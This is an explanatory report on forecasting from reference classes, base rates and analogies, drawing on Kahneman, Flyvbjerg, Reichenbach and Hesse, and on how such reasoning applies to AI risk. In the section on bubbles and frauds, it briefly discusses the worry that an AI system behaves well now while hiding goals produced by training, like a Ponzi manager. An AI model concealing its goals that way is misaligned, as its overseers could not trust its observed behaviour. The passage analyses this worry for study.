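# Judging the Risks of New Technologies by Analogy to Past Frauds and Bubbles

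## What it means to judge a technology by past cases

People who want to know how a new technology will turn out often start from older ones. British investors invested heavily in railway companies in the 1840s, American investors did the same with internet companies in the late 1990s, and both times share prices collapsed. Commentators now cite both episodes when discussing artificial intelligence (AI). Others compare AI companies, or the AI systems themselves, to frauds that looked sound until they failed. All of them are forecasting from precedent, and how well they do it depends on which precedents they choose and what they try to conclude from them.

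### Reference classes, base rates and analogies

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to estimate how it will turn out. The *base rate* is the share of those past cases that had a given outcome. If 30 of 100 bridges of a certain design needed major repairs within twenty years, the base rate of major repairs is 30 percent. An engineer who knows nothing else about the next bridge of that design could reasonably start from that number.

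Forecasters take the *outside view* when they work from the outcomes of a reference class, and the *inside view* when they reason about the details and causes of the particular case. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a team that has to design an academic curriculum. One can estimate how long the work will take from the planned curriculum and the people designing it, which is the inside view, or look up how long earlier teams took, which is the outside view.

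In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a procedure for combining the two views, which *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) summarises in five steps. The forecaster picks a class of similar cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, makes an inside prediction for the case at hand, estimates how well such predictions match outcomes, and then moves the prediction towards the class average. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.3, the forecaster keeps 30 percent of the gap between the prediction and the average.

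An analogy to one past case is much weaker evidence than a base rate. Comparing AI to the dot-com boom, for example, can show that a crash is possible and suggest a mechanism to look for, such as unprofitable companies selling shares to people who expect to resell them. It cannot show how often booms end in a crash, because that also requires counting the ones that didn't. Adding more cases does not help if they were chosen for how they ended. To get a base rate, someone has to set the criteria for inclusion first and then count every case that meets them, including the uneventful ones.

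People confuse reference class forecasting with analogy so often that Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), recommended dropping the term "outside view." Kokotajlo defines reference class forecasting as computing a probability from how often similar events occurred in similar situations, and agrees that some people use the term for mere analogies. A rough test from the same debate is that a forecaster has only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another.

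### The reference class problem

Even a forecaster who counts honestly faces a problem, because one case belongs to many classes. Suppose a hypothetical company opens this year with venture capital, sells software to hospitals, and has a founder who has already built and sold one business. Suppose also that the records show the following.

| Class | Companies on record | Failed within five years | Failure rate |
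|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by venture capital | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| Sells software to hospitals | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Founder has already sold a business | 50 | 10 | 20% |

All three rates are correct, and the company belongs to all three classes. An investor who will double the stake if the company survives and lose it all if it fails should invest whenever the chance of failure is below 50 percent. The investor should therefore refuse based on the first row but accept based on either of the other two. The difficulty of choosing which row to use, which the table doesn't resolve, is called the *reference class problem*.

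The obvious remedy is to look only at companies with all three features. But the records may contain only two of them, and if one failed, the resulting 50 percent failure rate would be very unreliable. Even the 50 companies in the bottom row give an imprecise estimate, since 10 failures out of 50 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent. Theising and colleagues describe this conflict in general terms. Forecasters want a large class of similar cases, but enlarging the class brings in less similar ones. Forecasters also need to define the outcome carefully. In Theising and colleagues' data on 21,808 US firms, about 76 percent were still present after five years and 48 percent after ten, but the other 24 and 52 percent did not necessarily fail, because a firm can also leave such data when another firm buys it.

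The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. In one of his examples, nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, and together they don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because consumptive Englishmen might mostly die there or mostly recover. Venn granted that in practice one would go by the illness, since a man's lungs probably matter more to his health than his birthplace does. But he pointed out that this judgment uses knowledge from outside the two statistics. In present terms, choosing which group of past cases to use for an outside view requires some inside view of the case at hand.

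Venn also noticed that an insurer could safely use either table as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. But the mix would soon change, because consumptive Englishmen would learn to describe themselves in whichever way got them the better price. Similarly, in arguments about technology, each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion, a habit called *reference class tennis*.

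Most later writers start from Hans Reichenbach's rule, which is to judge a case by the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He gave it in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. For a man of forty with tuberculosis, the class is men of forty with tuberculosis, and a careful physician will take an X-ray to narrow it further. Reichenbach justified the rule by counting correct predictions. If an event happens in half the cases of a class, anyone who always bets on it will be right half the time. Suppose the class is then split into two equal parts, and the event happens in a quarter of the cases in the first part and three quarters in the second. Someone who bets against the event in the first part and for it in the second will be right 75 percent of the time. The physician can ignore features that don't change the rate, such as the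 first letter of the patient's name.

The rule runs out where Venn's example begins, with two overlapping classes and no data on the overlap. Reichenbach held that one can then infer nothing and must collect more data. Paul Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019), disagrees. Thorn's method takes pairs with one member from each class and keeps only the pairs whose members had the same outcome. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of the remaining pairs in which the event happened is

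r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

For the invented company, the venture capital rate of 60 percent and the hospital software rate of 30 percent combine to about 39 percent, which seems sensible. But the rates of 30 and 20 percent combine to just under 10 percent, lower than either, because the formula treats 50 percent as neutral and counts each lower rate as a separate reason to expect survival. This is correct if half of all companies fail and the two features are independent among failures and among survivors. If only a quarter of all companies fail, the same independence assumption gives about 24 percent. The result therefore depends on the overall failure rate, which depends on which companies someone chooses to count.

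Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that this difficulty affects the other accounts of probability as well as frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Many philosophers had long associated it with frequentism. On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, which depends on how one divides up the cases. On the logical account, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence one counts. On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and the number depends on how one describes the set-up. Subjectivists, for whom a probability is a person's degree of belief, can avoid the problem by permitting any consistent set of beliefs, but then their account gives no guidance about which number to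 hold. If they require beliefs to match known frequencies, they too must say which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts Hájek's point and concludes that relabelling a probability as a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, because the hard part is knowing which objective facts should constrain the belief.

### One forecast and many forecasts

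Insurers and hospitals nevertheless make useful predictions about individuals every day. Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain how in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They distinguish between assigning one probability to one case and choosing a model that makes predictions about many cases.

Their illustration of the single case comes from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them pay. Nine of the ten boy scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if one goes by the whole crowd, 0.1 if one goes by the scouts and 0.33 if one goes by the Canadians. (The invented totals do in fact settle the matter. If Alfred had not paid, nine other scouts and two other Canadians would make eleven payers, and only ten people paid. Real cases rarely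 come with such complete counts.)

Disagreements between predictions are easier to resolve when there are many cases. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will need readmission, and they often disagree by more than five percentage points. The hospital can divide the disputed patients into those model A rates as higher risk and those model B does, then look at the larger group. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than five points, so at least one must be more than two and a half points from the true readmission rate. The hospital can count the readmissions, see which model is off, and correct it. Each correction lowers that model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, for models that start out reasonably accurate, about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points should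 bring the two within five points of each other on 95 percent of cases.

We cannot check forecasts about a technology that arrives only once by counting outcomes across many cases. One example is *advanced AI*, meaning AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. If one forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent and another at 40 percent, there is only one case to check, and its outcome is still in the future. Even when we know the outcome, we will not be able to tell from it which forecast was right. Reichenbach similarly observed that we cannot tell from a single throw of a die whether a probability is 5/6 or 3/4.

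Forecasters could test their models on hundreds of technologies, of which advanced AI is only one. These tests would be worthwhile because they would expose models that are bad at forecasting technologies in general. But good results would only guarantee that a model is accurate for most technologies. Two models can agree on 95 percent of technologies and still disagree widely on the rest, which are likely to include the unusual ones.

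Reichenbach thought that probabilities could guide action even when an event happens only once, because each decision belongs to the long series a person makes. Someone who always bets on the more probable outcome, allowing for the stakes, will do best over the whole series. This is a good defence of acting on base rates when people can recover from their mistakes. It is weaker where one mistake could end the series, and it does not show which base rate to use.

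### Bubbles, frauds and three separate questions

Most of the comparisons in this report are to past bubbles or frauds. A *bubble* is a rise in asset prices beyond what later returns justify, followed by a large fall. Bubbles can form without anyone lying, because buyers can be too hopeful. A *fraud* is deliberate deception for gain. A *Ponzi scheme* is a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and presents the payments as profit. Suppose a promoter takes $1,000 from each of ten people, promises 10 percent a month and invests none of the money. The promoter can pay out $1,000 every month for ten months before the money is gone, and for longer if new investors keep joining. Until then, investors receive the same payments they would get from an honest fund with those returns.

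People on both sides of the argument about AI risk draw analogies to past frauds and bubbles. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat warnings of an AI catastrophe as part of the same hype that is used to sell AI products. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of such a catastrophe, wrote a dialogue in which a Ponzi salesman offers past payments as proof of safety. He was responding to people who treat the good behaviour of present AI systems as evidence about how future ones will behave.

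Arguments from past frauds and bubbles tend to conflate three questions: whether a price is too high, whether someone is lying, and whether the technology can do serious harm. In past cases, the answers have differed. Railway shares in the 1840s were far too expensive, yet trains still run on lines from that period. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The cars worked and there was no bubble, but the fraud led to real air pollution. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, came to market around 1930 without a speculative mania. Nobody hid the damage they did to the ozone layer, because nobody knew about it until chemists worked out the danger in 1974.

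The answers are related to some extent. If a company has faked its demonstrations, its systems can do less than it claims, which is a reason to lower one's estimate of the harm they could do. A high share price alone is not a reason to lower that estimate, because investors can overpay for a machine that works, as they did with railways. A crash would cut the money available for new AI systems but leave the existing ones in use.

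The two uses also differ in who is suspected of lying. When a critic calls AI a con, the suspect is a company, and people can check by testing its products and reading its accounts. In the Ponzi comparison, the suspect is the AI system, which takes the place of the dishonest fund manager. The worry is about a *hidden cause*, an unobserved fact that produces what people observe. This is the manager's honesty in the case of a fund, and the goals that training has produced in the case of an AI system. A company can be honest about such a system and still be wrong about the system's goals, and an audit of the company's books would not reveal the mistake.

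## The case for starting from past cases

Supporters of the outside view mostly accept that a forecaster has to choose a reference class and can choose badly. They argue that reasoning from a project's details goes wrong more often, and nearly always toward optimism. People expect their own project to finish sooner, cost less and earn more than similar projects did. A record of how those projects turned out, failures included, does not have this bias, so even a rough one can improve the forecast.

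### Kahneman's curriculum team

The EA Forum's example of a curriculum team comes from Kahneman's own experience. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. The team included teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year they had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long it would take to submit a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

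Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had written a curriculum from scratch, and how long they had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared with those, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team debated this for a few minutes and went back to work. It finished eight years later. By then Kahneman had left and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm. No school ever used the book.

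Fox already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but he hadn't connected the two, and his estimate was as hopeful as everyone else's. Ignorance of statistics can't explain why the team carried on either. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes the version of the story that Kahneman published in 1993, in which the people in the room were experts in the logic of forecasting and none of them questioned the figures.

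Kahneman calls the match between Fox's forecast and the eight years a fluke, and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. Fox's survey drew only on his memory of teams he happened to know about. Kahneman bases his case on the more general argument that a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and can reveal that an inside forecast is nowhere near it.

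He says the gap arises because a plan lists the steps people can foresee, while most delays come from events they can't. In his team's case, these included divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with the bureaucracy. Each such event is unlikely, but there are many of them. If a project faces twenty independent setbacks, each with a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The completion times of past teams include the delays from whatever went wrong for them, so a forecaster who uses those times allows for setbacks without having to predict which ones will occur.

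Kahneman starts with the base rate, which he calls the baseline, and adjusts it for the details of the case, as in the procedure he proposed with Tversky. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start with the average for women in the city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. For the curriculum team, the baseline was a 40 percent chance of failure and seven to ten years of work, and Fox's rating of the team as "slightly below average" called for a slightly worse forecast.

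In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo generalized from the episode. (Dan Lovallo is a professor of business strategy who worked on several of the studies below.) They argued that managers tend to treat each problem as unique, and that this causes two opposite errors. Managers' forecasts are too optimistic because they are based on plans and scenarios, but managers are also too cautious about risk because they look at each gamble alone. A bet with even chances of winning $200 or losing $100 loses money half the time. Ten such bets lose money overall only 17 percent of the time, and a hundred do so less than once in a thousand. A company that makes many such decisions should therefore worry less about each one than its managers usually do, provided that the odds it has assumed are realistic.

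In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), the economist Robin Hanson repeated this work's boldest claim, that the outside view will usually produce the more realistic forecast if people use both methods equally well. He wondered whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations took. Because the claim about the outside view assumes equal skill, it doesn't support choosing a hasty analogy over a careful analysis.

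### Why supporters distrust insiders

The largest body of evidence about inside forecasts comes from public works. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) reported that, after adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost on average 45 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. New rail lines carried about half the passengers planners had predicted. The cost forecasts had not become more accurate over the seventy years of data.

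Flyvbjerg found good evidence of bias in such errors, which planners often blame on poor data and imperfect models. If the planners' explanation were right, some projects would have come in over the forecast and others under it, with an average error near zero, and the errors would have shrunk as data and models improved. Instead, the average was far from zero and the errors did not shrink. This doesn't show whether the planners were fooling themselves or other people.

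Flyvbjerg thinks they did both. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which there was nobody to deceive. Psychology students gave what they thought were realistic predictions of when they would finish their honours theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70 percent finished late, even though they made the predictions towards the end of the year. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*, the tendency of people to underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that most similar tasks ran late.

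Adding a safety margin to the plan helps less than one might expect, because people stay too close to the first number they see. In another experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, estate agents valued a house after visiting it and reading a ten-page booklet about it. The booklets differed only in the asking price, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 11 percent. The agents' valuations followed the asking price, though the agents denied that it had influenced them. In a construction project, people stay close to the plan's figures in the same way. Eurotunnel told investors in 1987 that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs in digging the Channel Tunnel, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast.

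Other forecasts are deliberately wrong. Cities compete for national money to build railways, and a city that gives an honest estimate will lose to one that doesn't. Flyvbjerg calls this *strategic misrepresentation*. The Sydney Opera House shows how much of an error it can explain. The government of New South Wales announced a budget of 7 million Australian dollars shortly before an election, and the building cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400 percent. The architect's son, Kim Utzon, says that the announced budget was an eighth of the real one. If he is right, the real budget was about 56 million and the overrun was about 80 percent, though Utzon himself puts it at 100. Most of the 1,400 percent would then reflect a political decision rather than the planners' misjudgment of the work.

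Supporters also distrust claims that a project is unique, because people can say this about any project. A new project always differs from the old ones in some way, such as having a better contractor or newer software, but the people who ran the old projects could have pointed to differences of their own. Supporters therefore ask for evidence that a difference changes the outcome. Kahneman asked Fox for such evidence, and Fox could think of nothing in the team's favour. Flyvbjerg would let managers use a lower figure than the class suggests only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on past projects. Similarly, in *Deciding How to Decide*, Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) advise executives to suspect overconfidence before they credit a project with being extraordinary when the forecast return on an investment is one that no similar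 project has earned.

### Reference class forecasting in three steps

Flyvbjerg's method, *reference class forecasting*, has three steps. The forecaster first identifies a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. The forecaster then works out how outcomes in that class were distributed, and finally places the new project in that distribution. The method does not involve predicting the particular events that will delay the project or raise its cost.

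In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the UK Department for Transport. For roads they used 172 completed projects. The overrun was no more than 10 percent in 40 percent of these projects, and no more than 32 percent in 80 percent. A planner who adds 32 percent to the estimate for a new road therefore has a one in five chance of going over budget, provided the estimate is about as good as the earlier ones were. Flyvbjerg calls the added percentage an *uplift*. The figures below are for a road and a railway that planners first estimate at £100 million each.

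| Accepted risk of going over budget | Road uplift | Road budget | Rail uplift | Rail budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | £115m | 40% | £140m |
| 20% | 32% | £132m | 57% | £157m |
| 10% | 45% | £145m | 68% | £168m |

The class gives a range of outcomes, and the client has to decide how much risk to accept. Flyvbjerg recommends the higher uplifts for a single project with no other source of funds. He considers the 50 percent row suitable for an investor with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. That row looks slightly too low even for such an investor. The average overrun on roads was about 20 percent, compared with 15 percent in the table, because a few very large overruns pull the average up. A department that added only 15 percent to every road budget would probably run short overall.

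The first recorded use of the uplifts came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 percent, for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and calculated that the tram would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance, both more than the promoters' total.

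Arup judged that the promoters had prepared their lower estimate rigorously, using a database of costs and comparisons with other British light rail schemes. Supporters expect the outside view to help even when an estimate is careful, because the planners of earlier railways had presumably done careful work too, and their projects still cost far more than forecast. Arup thought the uplifts might even be too small, since Flyvbjerg and Cowi had derived them for projects at final approval and the tram had not reached that stage. But one budget review can't show that the method forecasts well. That would require comparing forecasts with final costs over many projects.

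The method can also be abused. Flyvbjerg's rail class groups metros, light rail and high-speed lines because statistical tests showed similar risks, but a promoter with money at stake who dislikes the answer could argue for a different grouping. This is the reference class problem again. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo recommends that everyone involved, including the most senior decision maker, agree on the cases before anyone sees what they imply. Flyvbjerg adds that people who deliberately misstate costs don't want a better method. He proposes that independent bodies review their forecasts and that promoters bear the risk of being wrong.

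### Experiments on forecasting from past cases

The record of cost overruns shows that inside forecasts of large projects are poor, but showing that forecasters do better when they use past cases requires comparing methods on the same questions.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, compared unaided judgment with the use of past cases in forecasting conflicts, where each case looks very different from the last. Experts predicted the decisions that people made in eight conflicts. Those who relied on unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time. Green and Armstrong also had experts list past conflicts, rate how similar each was to the new one, and match the way each ended with one of the possible outcomes. An administrator then derived a forecast from the lists, so the experts could not steer it towards the answer they already favoured. These forecasts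 were right 46 percent of the time.

Guessing would have done nearly as well as the unaided experts. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* puts the success rate of chance at 28 percent for a later study of such conflicts by the same researchers. The experts were also no more accurate when they felt confident. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a notice from a society for operations research, reports that 28 percent of 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 percent of 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, that difference could be luck, but it gives no reason to trust the experts who felt sure.

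Green and Armstrong's best result, 60 percent, came from experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts may have done better partly because people who have lived through a similar conflict probably know more about such conflicts in general. The gain from 32 to 46 percent is better evidence for the procedure, although eight conflicts are a small sample.

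*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, found that structured analogies gave correct forecasts 45 percent of the time and simulated interaction 62 percent. In simulated interaction, people take the roles of the parties and play the conflict out. They work entirely from the details of the case at hand, so the result is evidence that past cases don't always beat the details. The thesis supports the narrower conclusion that experts who only think hard about a conflict forecast it badly. Looking at similar conflicts helps them, and a good model of the current conflict can too.

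Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, asked how many past cases a forecaster should use. In their first test, on private-equity investors, who buy and later resell companies, a whole class of comparable investments gave better results than a few analogies the investors already knew. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* describes one such exercise. A group of investors forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path step by step, and their median forecast was about 50 percent. They then compared the investment with categories of similar ones and found that they expected more than twice what the most similar had returned. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, a second-hand account of Lovallo's research, reports that investors expected only 50 percent more from their own deal than from comparable ones, and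 that they sharply lowered their forecasts when they saw the difference. Neither account gives the investment's eventual return, so the exercise shows that the investors were inconsistent but not how far off they were.

In the second test, Lovallo and colleagues asked ordinary filmgoers to rate how similar a new film was to earlier ones. They then forecast the new film's revenue as an average of the earlier films' revenues, weighted by similarity. Suppose three earlier films are rated 8, 5 and 2 out of ten for similarity, and earned $40 million, $90 million and $200 million. The weighted average is (8 × 40 + 5 × 90 + 2 × 200) / 15, or $78 million. Using only the most similar film would give a forecast of $40 million, and weighting all three equally would give $110 million.

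Courtney and colleagues report that for 19 widely released films, these forecasts were on average twice as accurate as forecasts from expert opinion and standard regression. They were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. The raters knew only a brief summary of the plot, the stars and a few other features. In McKinsey's interview, Lovallo says that adding the similarity ratings to the usual variables, such as budget, gave an average error of 25 percent with a class of 40 comparison films.

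Lovallo took these results to the head of a studio, who said his own forecasts were off by 100 percent on average. His examples were of a film forecast to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million, which are errors of 50 percent, so the comparison is loose. The studio head usually compared a new film with one earlier film, and never more than two. Lovallo offered to be paid only if the forecasts helped, but the studio head still declined. He chose twelve films a year, expected to keep the job for only a few years, and did not want evidence that he should have chosen differently. Flyvbjerg's city officials have a similar motive for preferring less accurate forecasts.

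Nineteen films are too few to establish how large the advantage is. The published study also compared similarity weighting with regression models, which already use many past films. The evidence that using many cases works better than using one or two familiar ones therefore comes mainly from the private-equity test and the studio head's account of his own errors.

Events in world politics are closer to the kind that people consider unique. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, ran an experiment within four yearly forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module that took less than an hour. It covered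 comparison classes and base rates, averaging different estimates, using statistical models, and common biases.

They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives 70 percent to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and someone who gives it 50 percent scores 0.5. According to the paper's summary, the training improved scores by 6 to 11 percent, though the detailed results show a gain of 12 percent in the second year. The gains are modest. A fall from 0.40 to 0.36, for example, is about what a forecaster would get by putting 58 percent on the right answer instead of 55. But the training was short, the effect appeared in all four years, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute the effect to differences between the groups.

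It is less certain how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used, and forecasts that used comparison classes tended to score better than those that used most of the other principles. Chang and colleagues compared forecasts on the same question, so easy questions can't account for this. But the reason may be that better forecasters are more likely to look for a base rate. The first year's results are also evidence against giving comparison classes all the credit. The researchers trained another group instead to question their assumptions, look for the main causes at work and imagine the best and worst cases. That group improved by 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for the group that learned about base rates.

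People who build AI forecasters have adopted the same advice. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) instructs a language model to start with groups of similar events and base its first estimate on how often such events occur. Another instructs the model to give the base rate if it can't answer the question. Researchers can easily test this advice on an AI forecaster by putting the same questions to the same model with and without the instruction. In studies of people, the forecasters who choose to use base rates may be better forecasters to begin with.

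### Does the case hold for something new?

All these tests drew on plentiful past cases, and most had quick answers. Hundreds of films open every year and earn most of their money within months. The tournament questions also had to resolve within months so that researchers could score them. Roads and railways take longer to finish, but Flyvbjerg had decades of completed projects to count. The tests' success shows that people neglect useful statistics that are available, but it doesn't show how well the method works when the closest past cases are only distantly similar.

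Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes without precedent, and that a suitable class of past cases is harder to find for a new technology. But he argues that most projects that feel new are new only to the people running them. A city building its first metro has no experience of its own, but dozens of other cities have already built one. He expects the outside view to help most in such cases, because planners without experience are the most prone to optimism.

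For technologies that are new to everyone, supporters can cite a RAND Corporation study, described by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, of 44 pioneer chemical plants built by companies such as 3M, DuPont and Texaco. On average, the plants cost more than twice the initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half were producing at less than 75 percent of their design capacity, and a quarter at less than 50 percent. The engineers knew they were doing something new and still greatly underestimated the difficulties. The average overrun of more than 100 percent is much larger than those for roads and railways, which suggests that insiders' forecasts get worse as the work becomes less familiar.

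When something new has no close precedents, supporters would describe it more abstractly until it fits a class of past cases. Each of these plants, for example, was among the first of its kind, but together they form a class of first attempts, and the next company to build a pioneer plant can use their record. Lovallo does the same with the medical scanner that the music company EMI brought to market in the 1970s. Nothing quite like the scanner existed, but there had been other new medical devices, and other companies had entered the field from outside. By Lovallo's account, such entrants had a low chance of success. EMI lost money and left the market to established firms such as Siemens, although the scanner saved many lives and won its inventor a Nobel Prize.

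Lovallo says he has been able to find a reference class for every problem he has met. Building one can also be quick. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, compiled a list of 53 past counterinsurgencies in about a day and a half to help the American army rethink its strategy in Iraq.

It is less clear that forecasts from such classes are accurate. The pioneer plants show that insiders forecast badly when the technology is new, but a forecaster who relied on a loosely similar class might do badly too, and none of the experiments above compares the two kinds of forecast on first-of-a-kind cases. Lovallo also chose the class for EMI decades after the company had failed. Someone in 1972 could have chosen a different one, such as inventions that hospitals adopted quickly, and expected a success.

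An uplift works because planners are known to err in one direction. There is no comparable record of errors in judging whether a new technology will cause serious harm. The people who build it may underestimate the danger for the same reasons that planners underestimate costs. People who warn about it may give too much weight to a vivid scenario they have constructed, which is also an inside-view mistake. Distrust of insiders is a reason to look for a base rate in both cases, but it doesn't show whether to raise or lower the estimate.

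Courtney and colleagues advise executives to study many analogous cases when they don't know what causes success, and to rely on calculation when they do. McDonald's can calculate where to put another American restaurant, but to decide how to respond to public anger about obesity, it might look at what happened to companies that sold tobacco, firearms and fizzy drinks. On this view, ignorance of the causes is the main reason to use a reference class. Yudkowsky concludes nearly the opposite, and would trust the outside view only where the new case shares its causes with the old ones. *The Outside View's Domain* mocks comparisons that lack shared causes with a Plato who argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and who dismisses every difference between sleep and death as special pleading.

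## The case for requiring shared causes

The comparison of death to sleep fails because a sleeping body, unlike a dead one, keeps itself alive and recovers. Yudkowsky and others who require shared causes still accept many forecasts based on past cases, but they think a forecaster who has no idea what the shared causes are should not expect the same outcome.

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes a student who planned to finish each of the last three assignments nine or ten days before the deadline but finished them one or two days before. The student now plans to finish the next one eight days early. An observer should predict about one day early, whatever reasons the student gives for thinking this time will be different. The same person is doing the same kind of work, so the next assignment is like another ball from a barrel that has produced many similar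 balls. Yudkowsky accepts the experiments on the planning fallacy for the same reason. In one, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. He disagrees with other supporters of the outside view about how far the method works when the new case comes from a different barrel.

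### Similarities between cases and causes within them

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, in a 1966 book on models in science, distinguished two sets of relations in an analogy. *Horizontal* relations are the similarities and differences between the two cases. *Vertical* relations connect the features within one case, and for Hesse these had to be causal. Paul Bartha illustrates the distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) with an argument that Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have living creatures too. The horizontal similarities are strong, but the argument also depends on a vertical relation, which is whether orbiting the sun, turning on an axis or having a moon has anything to do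 with why the Earth has life.

Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy:

- The two cases must share observable properties.
- In the known case, the shared properties must be causally related to the one that the argument predicts.
- The new case must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the known case.

The old comparison of heat to a fluid met the third requirement for a while. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows downhill, and the comparison helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. But the total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and physicists discovered that the total amount of heat does not. On Hesse's account, this discovery made the analogy unacceptable.

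Counting similarities cannot replace these requirements. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but that is no reason to think that line segments of the same length are too. An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But because cold makes it harder for life to survive, Mars was a more promising place for life then than it is now.

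Bartha thinks Hesse was right to look at vertical relations but wrong to insist that they be causal. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. He knew that pointed metal rods attract laboratory electricity, and he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods, but they had occurred together so consistently that the prediction was reasonable. Franklin also proposed an experiment to test it, so he did not have to rely on the analogy for long.

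Bartha therefore requires that the known case have a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the predicted one, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the new case. Bartha (2020) turns this into a test in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*. One lists the *critical factors*, the features of the known case that are essential to the connection, and then looks for their counterparts in the new case. The analogy passes if at least one counterpart is definitely present and none is definitely absent. Passing makes the conclusion *prima facie plausible*, meaning worth investigating, but does not make it probable. An analogy can pass even when it is still unknown whether most of the counterparts are present.

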